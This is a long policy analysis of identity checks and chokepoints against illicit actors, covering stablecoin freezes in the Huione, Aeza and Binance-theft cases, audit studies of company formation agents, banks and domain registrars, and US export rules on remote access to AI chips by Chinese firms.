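The Cambodian group Huione ran a payment company and Huione Guarantee, a marketplace on the messaging app Telegram. Merchants there sold money laundering and other services to online scammers, and were paid mostly in USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin. Tether froze about $30 million of the group's tokens in July 2024. Huione then launched its own dollar token, USDH, and advertised it as safe from such freezes.

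In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, proposed cutting Huione off from American banks, and it finalised the rule that October. It estimated that the group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. Telegram also closed the channels of the group's marketplace, Huione Guarantee, in May 2025, and the marketplace shut down.

Huione's merchants moved to similar markets on Telegram, above all to Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a stake. According to Elliptic, a blockchain analytics company, Tudou was handling nearly as much money each day as Huione had within weeks. Almost all the business had moved, as it had when spammers left .cn for .ru. The merchants still took payment in USDT, which its issuer could freeze, even though Huione had offered them an alternative. Their customers evidently wanted a token that every exchange accepts.

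Such money is usually turned into cash at exchanges, so it can also be stopped there. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) asked several exchanges about payments from Huione. Binance, the largest, told ICIJ that crypto technology did not allow it to block deposits, and that it investigated users who dealt with the group. It did not say whether it had frozen funds or closed accounts. An exchange cannot stop anyone from sending tokens to an address, but it can refuse to credit the deposit or to let the customer withdraw it.

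### Aeza's payments

The July 2025 sanctions on Aeza, which later moved its IP addresses to front companies, listed one cryptocurrency address. According to TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* (2025), the address had received over $350,000, and money regularly moved from it to exchanges and payment companies around the world. TRM Labs also found indirect links to other cybercrime services and to Garantex, a sanctioned exchange.

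Chainalysis, another analytics company, described the address as an administrative wallet. Customers generally paid Aeza through a payment processor, a company that collects crypto for many businesses. The wallet received the processor's payouts and forwarded them to exchanges, and only occasionally received payments directly from customers.

This arrangement hides customers from blockchain analysts, because the processor's deposits for Aeza look like its deposits for anyone else. Freezing the processor's own wallets would also lock up its lawful clients' money. The sum is less than MaxiDed took in during an average year, so the listed address may have received only part of Aeza's income.

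In November 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Ilya Zakirov, whom it accused of setting up new companies and payment methods to keep Aeza running after it was sanctioned, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). No public figures show how much money went through the new channels.

### Freezing against moving

Stablecoins look like a chokepoint because two companies issue the two most important ones, and people want those two, as Huione's merchants found. The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 tested how much control that gives the issuers.

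Thieves whom analysts link to North Korea took about $6.36 billion from Binance's wallets on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Others froze funds during the day.

| Who froze | What | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
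| Tether | USDT | $1.57 billion by the end of the day |
| Circle | USDC | $800 million |
| Ripple | RLUSD, its stablecoin | $40 million |
| World Liberty Financial | USD1, its stablecoin | $27 million |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | Ether on the Arbitrum network | $19 million |

The amounts come from Daodu. Soon after the theft, TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) put the frozen total at about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the haul, and the amount still in the thieves' hands at about $2.4 billion. That leaves about $1.3 billion unaccounted for.

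The $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that can freeze them, although the council of Arbitrum, a smaller network on top of Ethereum, can intervene in an emergency. In one conversion, the thieves swapped $325 million of USDT for about $285 million of ether, according to *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (2026), by crypto research regulation lab. They gave up 12% of the money so that Tether could not freeze the rest, a loss thieves would accept. The loss was that large partly because they were selling a huge amount in a hurry. Somebody swapping a few thousand dollars would hardly affect the market and would lose far less.

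Within two days, however, the thieves were exchanging another token, TRX, for stablecoins and depositing these in decentralised lending and trading programs, where issuers may still be able to freeze them, according to EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026). They may have thought a freeze was unlikely to come in time.

The money was still not easy to spend after the thieves moved it out of stablecoins. By 7 November Elliptic had traced about $175 million into some 2,300 bitcoin, and neither the bitcoin nor the main ether holdings had moved, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Two weeks later the thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, transactions that combine several people's coins to hide whose are whose. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack,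 according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Exchanges were watching those wallets, which could explain why the money stayed there, but the thieves may simply have been waiting.

The Binance case was close to ideal for freezing. The victim noticed at once, the addresses were public, and the amounts were large enough for the issuers to act immediately. Payments to a bulletproof host have no victim to report them. Someone has to find the host's address first, and the issuer can then freeze only the balance at that moment. A host that cashes out every week, as Aeza may have done, would lose a few days' takings and could use a new address the next morning. A card seller that lost its bank, by contrast, lost months of holdback and then had to persuade another bank to accept it.

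Freezes also hit the wrong people. Daodu warns that an innocent person who sells something to a stranger for USDT may receive stolen tokens and have their address blocked. EMM Legal reports that only 3.6% of the addresses Tether has blacklisted have been removed from the list. No public evidence shows whether this is because Tether rarely makes mistakes or because its mistakes are hard to reverse. Tether also destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025, which makes a late appeal harder. Faster freezing would catch more stolen money but leave less time to check who owns it.

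### How buyers of compute pay

Large buyers of compute sign contracts for blocks of chips over months or years and pay the seller's invoices by bank transfer. The big cloud companies also let people open an account with a credit card, and offer invoicing to established customers. Small rental services are less strict about how customers pay. Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners of AI chips rent them out by the hour, has accepted cryptocurrency as well as cards, and on Akash, a decentralised marketplace, customers pay from a crypto wallet.

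Payment method tends to depend on the size of the bill. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips for 60 days would cost $28.8 million, while eight chips for a week would cost $2,688. A customer could pay the smaller bill in stablecoins without anyone noticing. Few sellers would accept the larger payment from an anonymous wallet, if only because their own bank would ask where the money came from.

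A bank transfer gives the seller a name that a bank has already checked, at no extra cost. But that name may belong to a reseller or a shell company, as it did when MaxiDed's merchants paid reputable hosts on time. The seller could require payment from an account in the customer's own name, which would catch some people paying through a third party but not a front company with its own bank account.

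Sellers learn less about a buyer's identity from a card payment. Levchenko and colleagues hid their identities and still got 76 prepaid card purchases authorised, though many of the sellers were screening for fraud. If the card is stolen, the seller gets someone else's identity.

Freezing a stablecoin payment for compute would usually come too late. By the time an investigator traced the payment, the renter would have finished with the chips, and the tokens would belong to the rental company, which may have done nothing wrong. Freezing makes more sense against a rental company that knowingly serves customers it shouldn't, but such a company could cash out as often as Aeza did.

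The complaints that closed the software sellers' accounts could also work against careless rental services if the law required those services to check customers' identities. An investigator could rent chips under a false name, pay by card and report the service to the card network. Losing its card account would hurt the service more than it would hurt a bulletproof host, because most of its customers are probably ordinary developers who would rather not pay in crypto. But without a legal requirement, the network has no reason to act. The trademark owners could cite a card network rule against counterfeit goods, while renting out a computer without checking a passport breaks no such rule.

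## Field tests of whether sellers check identity

A know-your-customer rule works only if sellers follow it, and the most direct way to find out whether they do is to pose as a customer. Researchers have done this on a large scale with banks and with firms that set up companies. For domain names, auditors have instead checked whether registrars' contact details for customers are accurate.

These tests measure different things, because a seller can check a customer at three levels. It can collect a document, such as a passport scan. It can verify the document, for example by requiring a notarised copy or looking up a company in a government register. And it can find the real owner. Hypercore, one of the fronts to which Aeza moved its IP addresses, was a genuine British company. It could have passed the first two checks with real incorporation papers that matched the register, without revealing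 its link to Aeza.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and sign contracts. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, expects governments to be able to find out who owns one. In practice, governments depend on the firms that set up companies for clients, because police powers stop at the border and few company registries recorded the real owners.

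In 2010–11, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested these firms by emailing 3,773 of them in 182 countries, sending 7,466 emails in all (*Global Shell Games*). They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company to reduce tax, limit liability and keep their business confidential. Each email asked for the price and which identity documents the firm required.

Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, including 22% that asked for no identification at all. The other 52% include refusals. Among the firms willing to sell, about 30% asked for no identification, and the rest divided almost evenly between those that accepted an ordinary copy and those that required a certified one, so only about a third would have verified the document. The experiment could not test whether the firms would find a hidden owner, because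 the consultants presented themselves as the owners.

In the main international sample, 8.4% of emails led to an offer of an anonymous company, so a customer would have to write to 12 firms on average to get one offer. If each email independently has that chance of success, sending 35 gives a 95% chance of at least one offer. Halving the share of lax sellers would raise the number needed to 70, which a determined buyer could still send in an afternoon.

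The researchers never bought a company, so some firms may have asked for identification later in the sale. They also found the firms through Google searches, which miss any that do not advertise online.

### Risky customers and reminders of the law

Findley and colleagues sent different versions of the email to firms chosen at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the "corruption" version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the "terrorism" version, the consultant was, for example, a Yemeni working for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. In other versions, a low-risk consultant mentioned the FATF rule or its penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

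| Version of the email | Firms that replied | Replies asking for certified ID | Uncertified ID | No ID | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 46% | 33% | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Terrorism risk | 42% | 37% | 26% | 13% | 24% |
| FATF rule mentioned | 51% | 33% | 32% | 17% | 18% |
| Penalties mentioned | 50% | 32% | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| Extra payment offered | 50% | 28% | 35% | 12% | 25% |

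The risky profiles mainly changed how many firms replied. Findley and colleagues say that firms that answered the corruption email were less likely to demand certified documents. In their counts, the share of all emails that drew such a demand fell from 18.9% to 15.2%, but nearly all of that fall comes from the lower reply rate. Firms that replied treated the suspicious customer much like the ordinary one, although the rules call for closer checks. The most careful firms may be the ones that did not reply, which weakens this comparison.

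Most firms that never replied had reasons unrelated to risk, since about nine in ten of them also ignored a harmless follow-up from the team. But the terrorism email got 13 percentage points fewer replies than the baseline, so some firms were screening customers by not replying.

Telling firms about the FATF rule made little difference. In a separate American sample, mentioning the tax authority, the IRS, cut offers of an anonymous company from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails, again mostly because fewer firms replied. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law.

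Offering firms extra money made them less likely to demand certified ID, and Findley and colleagues conclude that customers can bribe a significant proportion of firms. The evidence for that is weak. Firms were also less likely to offer an anonymous company outright after the bribe, although that change was small enough to be chance.

### Rich countries and tax havens

A customer seeking an anonymous company would have to email about 25 firms in tax havens, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. In the American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied did not ask for identification, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms asked for a certified document.

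The tax havens had been under heavy international pressure to license and inspect these firms, while the United States did neither. Firms in poor countries also did better than those in rich ones, so cost probably doesn't explain lax checks. But strict law is only a rough guide to behaviour. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) scored countries' financial transparency laws as of 2010 and compared the scores with how firms had answered the emails. The laws accounted for 17% of the variation in the firms' answers.

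The same paper reports a second round of more than 5,400 emails in 2020–21, after many countries had tightened their ownership rules. Offers of an anonymous company rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The list of firms changed between the rounds, so this is weak evidence that checks got worse, but it shows no clear improvement.

Public registers of owners, a popular reform in that decade, typically collect names without verifying them. For example, Britain's register listed an owner called Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

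### Banks and stand-ins

Banks face bigger fines and closer government inspection than company agents do. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, asked roughly 5,000 banks to open an account for one of a dozen companies. Lying to a bank can be a crime, so they used real companies that one of them owned and made no false statements in the emails. They sent 15,563 emails and received 3,532 replies.

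Companies based in Australia and New Zealand served as the baseline, while those in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested a risk of tax evasion, and those in Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea a risk of corruption. A trust in Pakistan suggested a risk of terrorist financing. Some emails added that the owner would not reveal his identity.

Only the Pakistani trust and the demand for secrecy clearly changed how banks answered. Banks refused or ignored these customers more often but did not ask them for more documents. Raising the company's stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million made no difference.

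The 2021 draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", but the abstract of the published article, in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes them as moderately responsive, with small effects. The researchers think banks routinely apply the same checklist to everyone. That would be harmless if the checklist were strict enough, and a bank that fully checked every customer would also look insensitive to risk.

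However, about a third of the replies that asked for identification did not insist on the owner's, and would have accepted the passport of the research assistant who wrote the email on the owner's behalf. Many shell companies have a nominee, a professional stand-in who serves as director on paper and may not know who the owner is. A seller can therefore verify the nominee's passport carefully without identifying the owner.

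In their later book on the shell company experiment, Findley and colleagues describe the case of Lu Zhang in New Zealand. A court convicted her of 74 counts of giving a false address, then discharged her when it became clear that she knew of no other crimes. The case also involved GT Group, which had set up shell companies used to launder money for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. A check on Zhang's address might have exposed the false entries, but she could not have told investigators about the other crimes.

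### Auditing domain name records

Anyone who buys a domain name gives the registrar a name and contact details, which registrars used to publish in the domain version of Whois. An early audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, found that nearly 5% of records had missing or obviously false details. GAO reported a sample of the errors to ICANN, and 33 remained uncorrected.

NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010), commissioned by ICANN, tested 1,419 domain names in five large endings such as .com. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, checked whether post could reach the address, whether other records linked the name to that address, and whether the registrant confirmed the details by phone. It found that 23% of records passed all three tests and 8% failed them all. The 23% probably understates accuracy, because owners who didn't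 answer the phone also failed. Under slightly looser rules, about 46% passed.

NORC found no stolen identities, because nobody it reached denied owning the domain. It suggested that criminals had little need to steal an identity when they could enter any name they liked.

ICANN then ran its own checks every six months. According to its *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Project Information* (2023), the share of domains whose phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses all worked fell from 65% in the first round to 56% in the last, in June 2018. But 98% of domains in that last round had at least one working phone number or email address.

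ICANN had planned to check registrants' identities in the programme's final phase but never did. It paused the programme after the EU's data protection law, GDPR, changed what registrars could publish. Yokoyama (2023) reported to ICANN's policy council that the organisation had considered four other ways of measuring accuracy and expected none of them to show who registrants were.

The audits did have some effect on bad records. In one 2017 round, ICANN opened 4,681 complaints and closed more than half before contacting a registrar, often because the details had already changed. About 70% of the 2,012 complaints it sent to registrars ended with the domain suspended.

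### Who hides, and how

Some domain owners use a privacy or proxy service, which replaces their contact details in the public record with its own. In *A Study of Whois Privacy and Proxy Service Abuse*, Clayton and Mansfield examined whether criminals use these services more than other people. They compared lawful businesses' domain names with names from 2012 and 2013 that criminals had registered, and had a contractor telephone a sample of the owners. They counted an owner as unreachable if the record used a privacy or proxy service, the number was missing or dead, or the person who answered denied registering the name.

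| Type of website | Used a privacy or proxy service | Unreachable by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed pharmacies | 55% | 92% |
| Legal pharmacies | 9% | 24% |
| Advance-fee fraud | 47% | 89% |
| Law firms | 13% | 34% |
| Phishing, on names bought for it | 31% | 93% |
| Banks | 28% | 45% |

Phishers used privacy and proxy services about as often as banks did. Of the phishing domain names without such a service, about 89% had no phone number that would reach the owner, because the numbers given were false or useless. A ban on privacy services would therefore have revealed few phishers, although it might have exposed more false records.

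False details can still help investigators. Clayton and Mansfield point out that people who invent many identities tend to leave patterns that link those identities. Some criminals also used their real names early in their careers. An obviously false record can help persuade a registrar to act.

Outsiders would find these audits harder to repeat today because registrars have rapidly expanded their own proxy services, according to CircleID's *New Data on Domain Name Contact Availability and Privacy*.

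The current debate is mostly about when registrars should check a new customer's contact details. They have 15 days, according to *Registration Data Issues*, a 2026 briefing for the GAC, the committee of governments that advises ICANN. The GAC wants registrars to finish the check before the domain name goes live, as Spamhaus had wanted for .cn.

A team reporting to the GNSO Council (2025), the policy council for generic domain endings, wrote that checks on contact details "resulted in" the 70% fall estimated by INFERMAL. However, INFERMAL's comparison with ordinary domain names found no significant effect.

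### Running the test on companies that rent out computers

Alrwais and colleagues ran a small version of these experiments when they signed up as resellers at two legitimate hosting companies under an invented name. The same approach would suit companies that rent out AI chips. Signing documents in a false name can be a crime, so researchers would do better to copy the bank study and have an assistant apply on behalf of a real company. They could record whether the seller asks for documents, checks them against a register and asks who owns the company. They could also rent a few chips for an hour, which would reveal any checks that an email exchange misses.

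Such a test would probably have far fewer sellers to work with. If 10 of 50 asked for nothing, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. If researchers divided the 50 among several customer profiles, the groups would be so small that only very large differences would be detectable. They could, however, approach each seller more than once, as they did with the banks.

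## The rules on compute customers and early evidence of evasion

Until recently, a company that rents out AI chips could have failed such a test without breaking the law, because US rules restricted who could buy the chips much more than who could rent them. The US rules matter most because American companies design most of the advanced chips, and US export law still applies to the chips when they are abroad.

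| Proposal or rule | Who does the checking | Whom they check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, October 2023 | Cloud companies | Buyers of enough compute to train the most advanced models | Proposal |
| US draft rule, January 2024 | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Every foreign customer | Apparently never finalised |
| US chip-licensing rule, January 2026 | Buyers in China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 | People who use those chips remotely | In force |
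| US remote access rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | Customers with links to China and other listed countries | In force, open to comment |

### The draft that would have covered everyone

Egan and Heim wanted to give governments early warning of dangerous AI projects and a more precise tool than a ban on selling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, started from a concern about hackers, who need only a cheap server. It based its January 2024 draft rule on President Trump's 2021 order about them. The draft would have required sellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and IP addresses. Sellers would also have had to write down their procedures and certify them to the government every year. The Commerce secretary could also have imposed "special measures" banning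 or restricting accounts for particular foreigners or whole countries.

In practice, the draft would have affected Americans too, because a seller cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Its requirement to report large AI training runs came from an order President Biden signed in October 2023.

The US Chamber of Commerce objected that programmes to deter abuse would work better than identity checks. Evidence from hosting gives this some support. MaxiDed's merchants might have passed an identity check, but a company that looks for scanning or spam can catch customers whose papers are in order. The draft went some way towards the Chamber's position by letting the Commerce Department exempt sellers with good enough abuse programmes. But these programmes depend on somebody noticing the abuse, and a company training an AI model sends no spam and attacks nobody, so nobody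 complains.

BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, focused on the AI reports. It wanted clear definitions and thresholds, and warned that the reports could violate the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a service provider may tell the government about its customers' data without a legal order. It also asked for a list of factors the secretary would have to weigh before using a special measure.

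The Commerce Department does not seem to have finalized the draft. The November 2026 rule is a separate measure that amends the export regulations, while the draft would have added a new part to the department's rules on technology transactions. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks rest on Trump's 2021 order, so the department could probably still revive them.

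### Why renting escaped the export rules

Export law traditionally covers things that cross a border. In January 2009 the Bureau issued an advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was outside the export regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a customer in Shanghai used a server in Singapore, the results of the calculation crossed the border but the chip stayed in Singapore. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's H100 chips could therefore rent access to any number of them.

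The Bureau closed a related gap in November 2023. Exporters then needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the unit receiving them was elsewhere. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could no longer buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian data centre.

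The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers with different licensing requirements (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026). It was partly an attempt to limit China's use of data centres abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section as its new worldwide licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the new licence, the apparently unintended result was that exporters were unsure whether the old requirement still applied. A year later, the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. The guidance added that "bona fide operators" of data centres did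 not have to stop using chips they already had.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) criticised the guidance for not defining that phrase. The firm also describes a GAO decision that added to the confusion, although GAO cannot force the Bureau to enforce a rule.

### Identity checks as a condition of sale

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now decides case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip power, below 21,000, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips must also fall within a memory bandwidth limit. The Bureau describes the chips covered as the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and anything weaker.

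The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), mostly protect American supply. For example, exporters may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as they ship to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the country.

One condition is a know-your-customer rule that requires the recipient to use "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised people, including those on the US lists of restricted foreign parties, from using the chips remotely. Applicants must also list remote users with links to any of eight named countries, according to the version of the rule displayed at the Federal Register.

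The weakness is that the recipient checks its own customers. A Chinese cloud company must turn away Chinese customers whom the US government distrusts, although China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions gives it a reason not to. The laboratory tests the hardware and cannot judge the recipient's customer checks. Russia's identity rule for .ru domain names had a similar weakness because it relied on registrars to do the checking.

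Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the US administration has also written many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks into individual deals, including sales to the Middle East, while refusing to enforce the rule itself.

### Section 744.24, step by step

The Commerce Department had been promising a replacement for the Diffusion Rule since May 2025. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing a rule that would stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau published the rule on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and can change after public comment. Its central part is a new Section 744.24 of the export regulations.

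The section controls chips according to what their owner will do with them, which lawyers call an end-use control. It does not make renting compute an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran.

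Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out.

Suppose a data centre company in Finland orders 5,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese car maker. If the American supplier knows of the plan, it needs a licence before it ships. If the Finnish company instead signs up the car maker two years later, the supplier has done nothing wrong, but the Finnish company needs a licence because the chips are going to a new use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale.

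The rule still applies if the car maker signs the contract through its Finnish subsidiary, because the ultimate parent is Chinese. Going through a reseller doesn't avoid it, since the rule covers indirect access too. Buying its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer doesn't exempt the Finnish company either. US export controls normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but the rule removes that exemption for these chips.

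The data centre therefore has to know who its customers are. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The summary of the rule gives no minimum stake, whereas Egan and Heim's proposal sets one of 25%. In field tests, many banks skipped the check on who owns a customer.

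The duty to check customers is broader than the duty to get a licence. Whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. A new Singapore company whose only shareholder is a private individual from China has no parent company, so it might not need a licence. The data centre operator would have to decide whether the company was really run from Singapore.

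The licence requirement applies when the chips that the Chinese customer can use add up to more than 12,000,000 units of TPP. The total counts the chips at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If the car maker rented 700 H200s in Helsinki and 300 in Tampere from linked sites, it would be over the threshold, though either site alone would be under it.

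The rule's effect could depend heavily on whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers from the listed countries together. The Bureau's introduction to the rule refers to compute for "an entity" from those countries, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 700 H200s each would fall below the threshold separately but far above it together. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and on how sites are added together.

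Data centres that served such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the grounds that they don't pose the same security threat. The exemption is large because some of China's biggest technology companies make their money from recommendations. It also depends on what the customer uses the chips for. The same H200s can rank videos or train a language model, and a cloud company often cannot see which they are doing.

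Section 744.24 seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in Virginia is never exported, and a "transfer" in the export regulations means a change of use or user within a foreign country. The 2024 draft would have covered a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes Section 744.24 as restricting sales to data centres in arms-embargoed nations, but its main effect is on data centres in other countries that serve customers from those nations.

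### Five countries with their own licence

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because the Bureau sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. The Commerce secretary can add countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia could therefore import chips without a licence but would still need one to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer.

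When rules cover only listed countries, a new data centre could open elsewhere, such as in Vietnam or Kazakhstan, though exports to some unlisted countries already need licences under older rules that the Bureau has now restored. The controls on Chinese customers are harder to escape by relocating because they apply to data centres in every foreign country. The Bureau has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export system.

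### How many chips make 12 million

TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equal to about 758 H100s.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Smallest number of chips above the threshold |
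|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| Strongest chip the January 2026 rule allows | – | just under 21,000 | 572 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

At a hypothetical $2 per chip per hour, renting 759 H100s would cost $1.1 million a month. The law therefore requires foreign data centres to look closely at customers they would probably know by name anyway, while no US rule requires sellers to identify smaller customers.

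The threshold is low compared with what the biggest AI developers use. Twelve million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. Chips averaging 40% of that could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in about twelve days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order treated a model as potentially useful for cyberattacks. But the Bureau also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes much less compute than training them. A low threshold also makes it harder for customers to stay under it by splitting their orders.

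A company could still split its rentals, taking 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centres, none of which would know about the others. The sites would not count as linked, and the company would have 3,500 chips in total. Training one model across distant sites is much slower than training it in one place, but the chips would work well enough for answering users' questions or training several smaller models.

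The threshold also counts chips, not hours. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for two days exceeds it with 480,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 700 for three years stays under it with about 18 million. Counting chips is practical because the data centre knows from the contract how many it is renting out and doesn't need to see how they are used.

### ByteDance in Norway and INF Tech in Jakarta

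The known cases of Chinese companies renting chips abroad all predate the November rule, and most were probably legal at the time, so they are better evidence of how these companies get access to chips than of evasion.

*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, and Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring used the chips at Nscale's data centre in Norway and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer.

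Two thousand B200s have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the new threshold, so Nscale would now need a licence to continue unless ByteDance uses the chips for TikTok's recommendations. ByteDance had not used a nominee to hide its ownership, so a check on Spring's ultimate parent would have identified it. An investor reading the filings would have had to look up the Singapore company to learn that ByteDance was the parent.

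In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a similar arrangement in Indonesia. INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, in a Jakarta data centre. The telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers from a supplier partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer on the US Entity List. INF Tech told the Journal that it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Under the Bureau's long-standing interpretation of the law, renting the chips needed no licence. Under the new rule, INF Tech's use of them would need a licence, as would sending more chips to Jakarta for anyone without an American parent company.

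### Megaspeed and the limits of an inspection

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware, is the main disputed case. Stan reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, and by October 2025 they were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export rules. Megaspeed has denied breaking the rules. Nvidia said at the time that it had investigated and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips, that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, and that Nvidia staff had visited several of its sites and found the chips where they should be.

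By visiting, Nvidia could confirm that the chips had not left the building, but counting machines would not reveal who was using them remotely, which is what the November rule is about. An inspector would need the contracts and access logs to identify the users, and would then have to work out who owned the customers.

Nvidia's assurance also looks weaker now, because a supplier's own customer checks are less convincing when its chief executive had a personal connection with the customer. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to Stan. The Information later reported that their ties enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Neither the resignation nor the report proves that Megaspeed broke the law.

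Nvidia had started to tighten its policy before the rule came out. It reportedly told cloud providers outside the United States that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). One reaction was "It will definitely hurt business." If Spring counts as Chinese, Nscale would have fallen far short of that share in 2025.

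Revenue share is a crude test. A large provider could earn 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers and rent them many times the 12 million TPP that the government allows without a licence, while a small provider could fail the test because of one modest contract. Nvidia does have leverage over cloud companies, however, because they need its next generation of chips and have few other places to get them. The government's 90-day deadline relies on the same leverage, since a data centre that ignores it loses future shipments but keeps the chips it has.

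### Objections and the Bureau's answers

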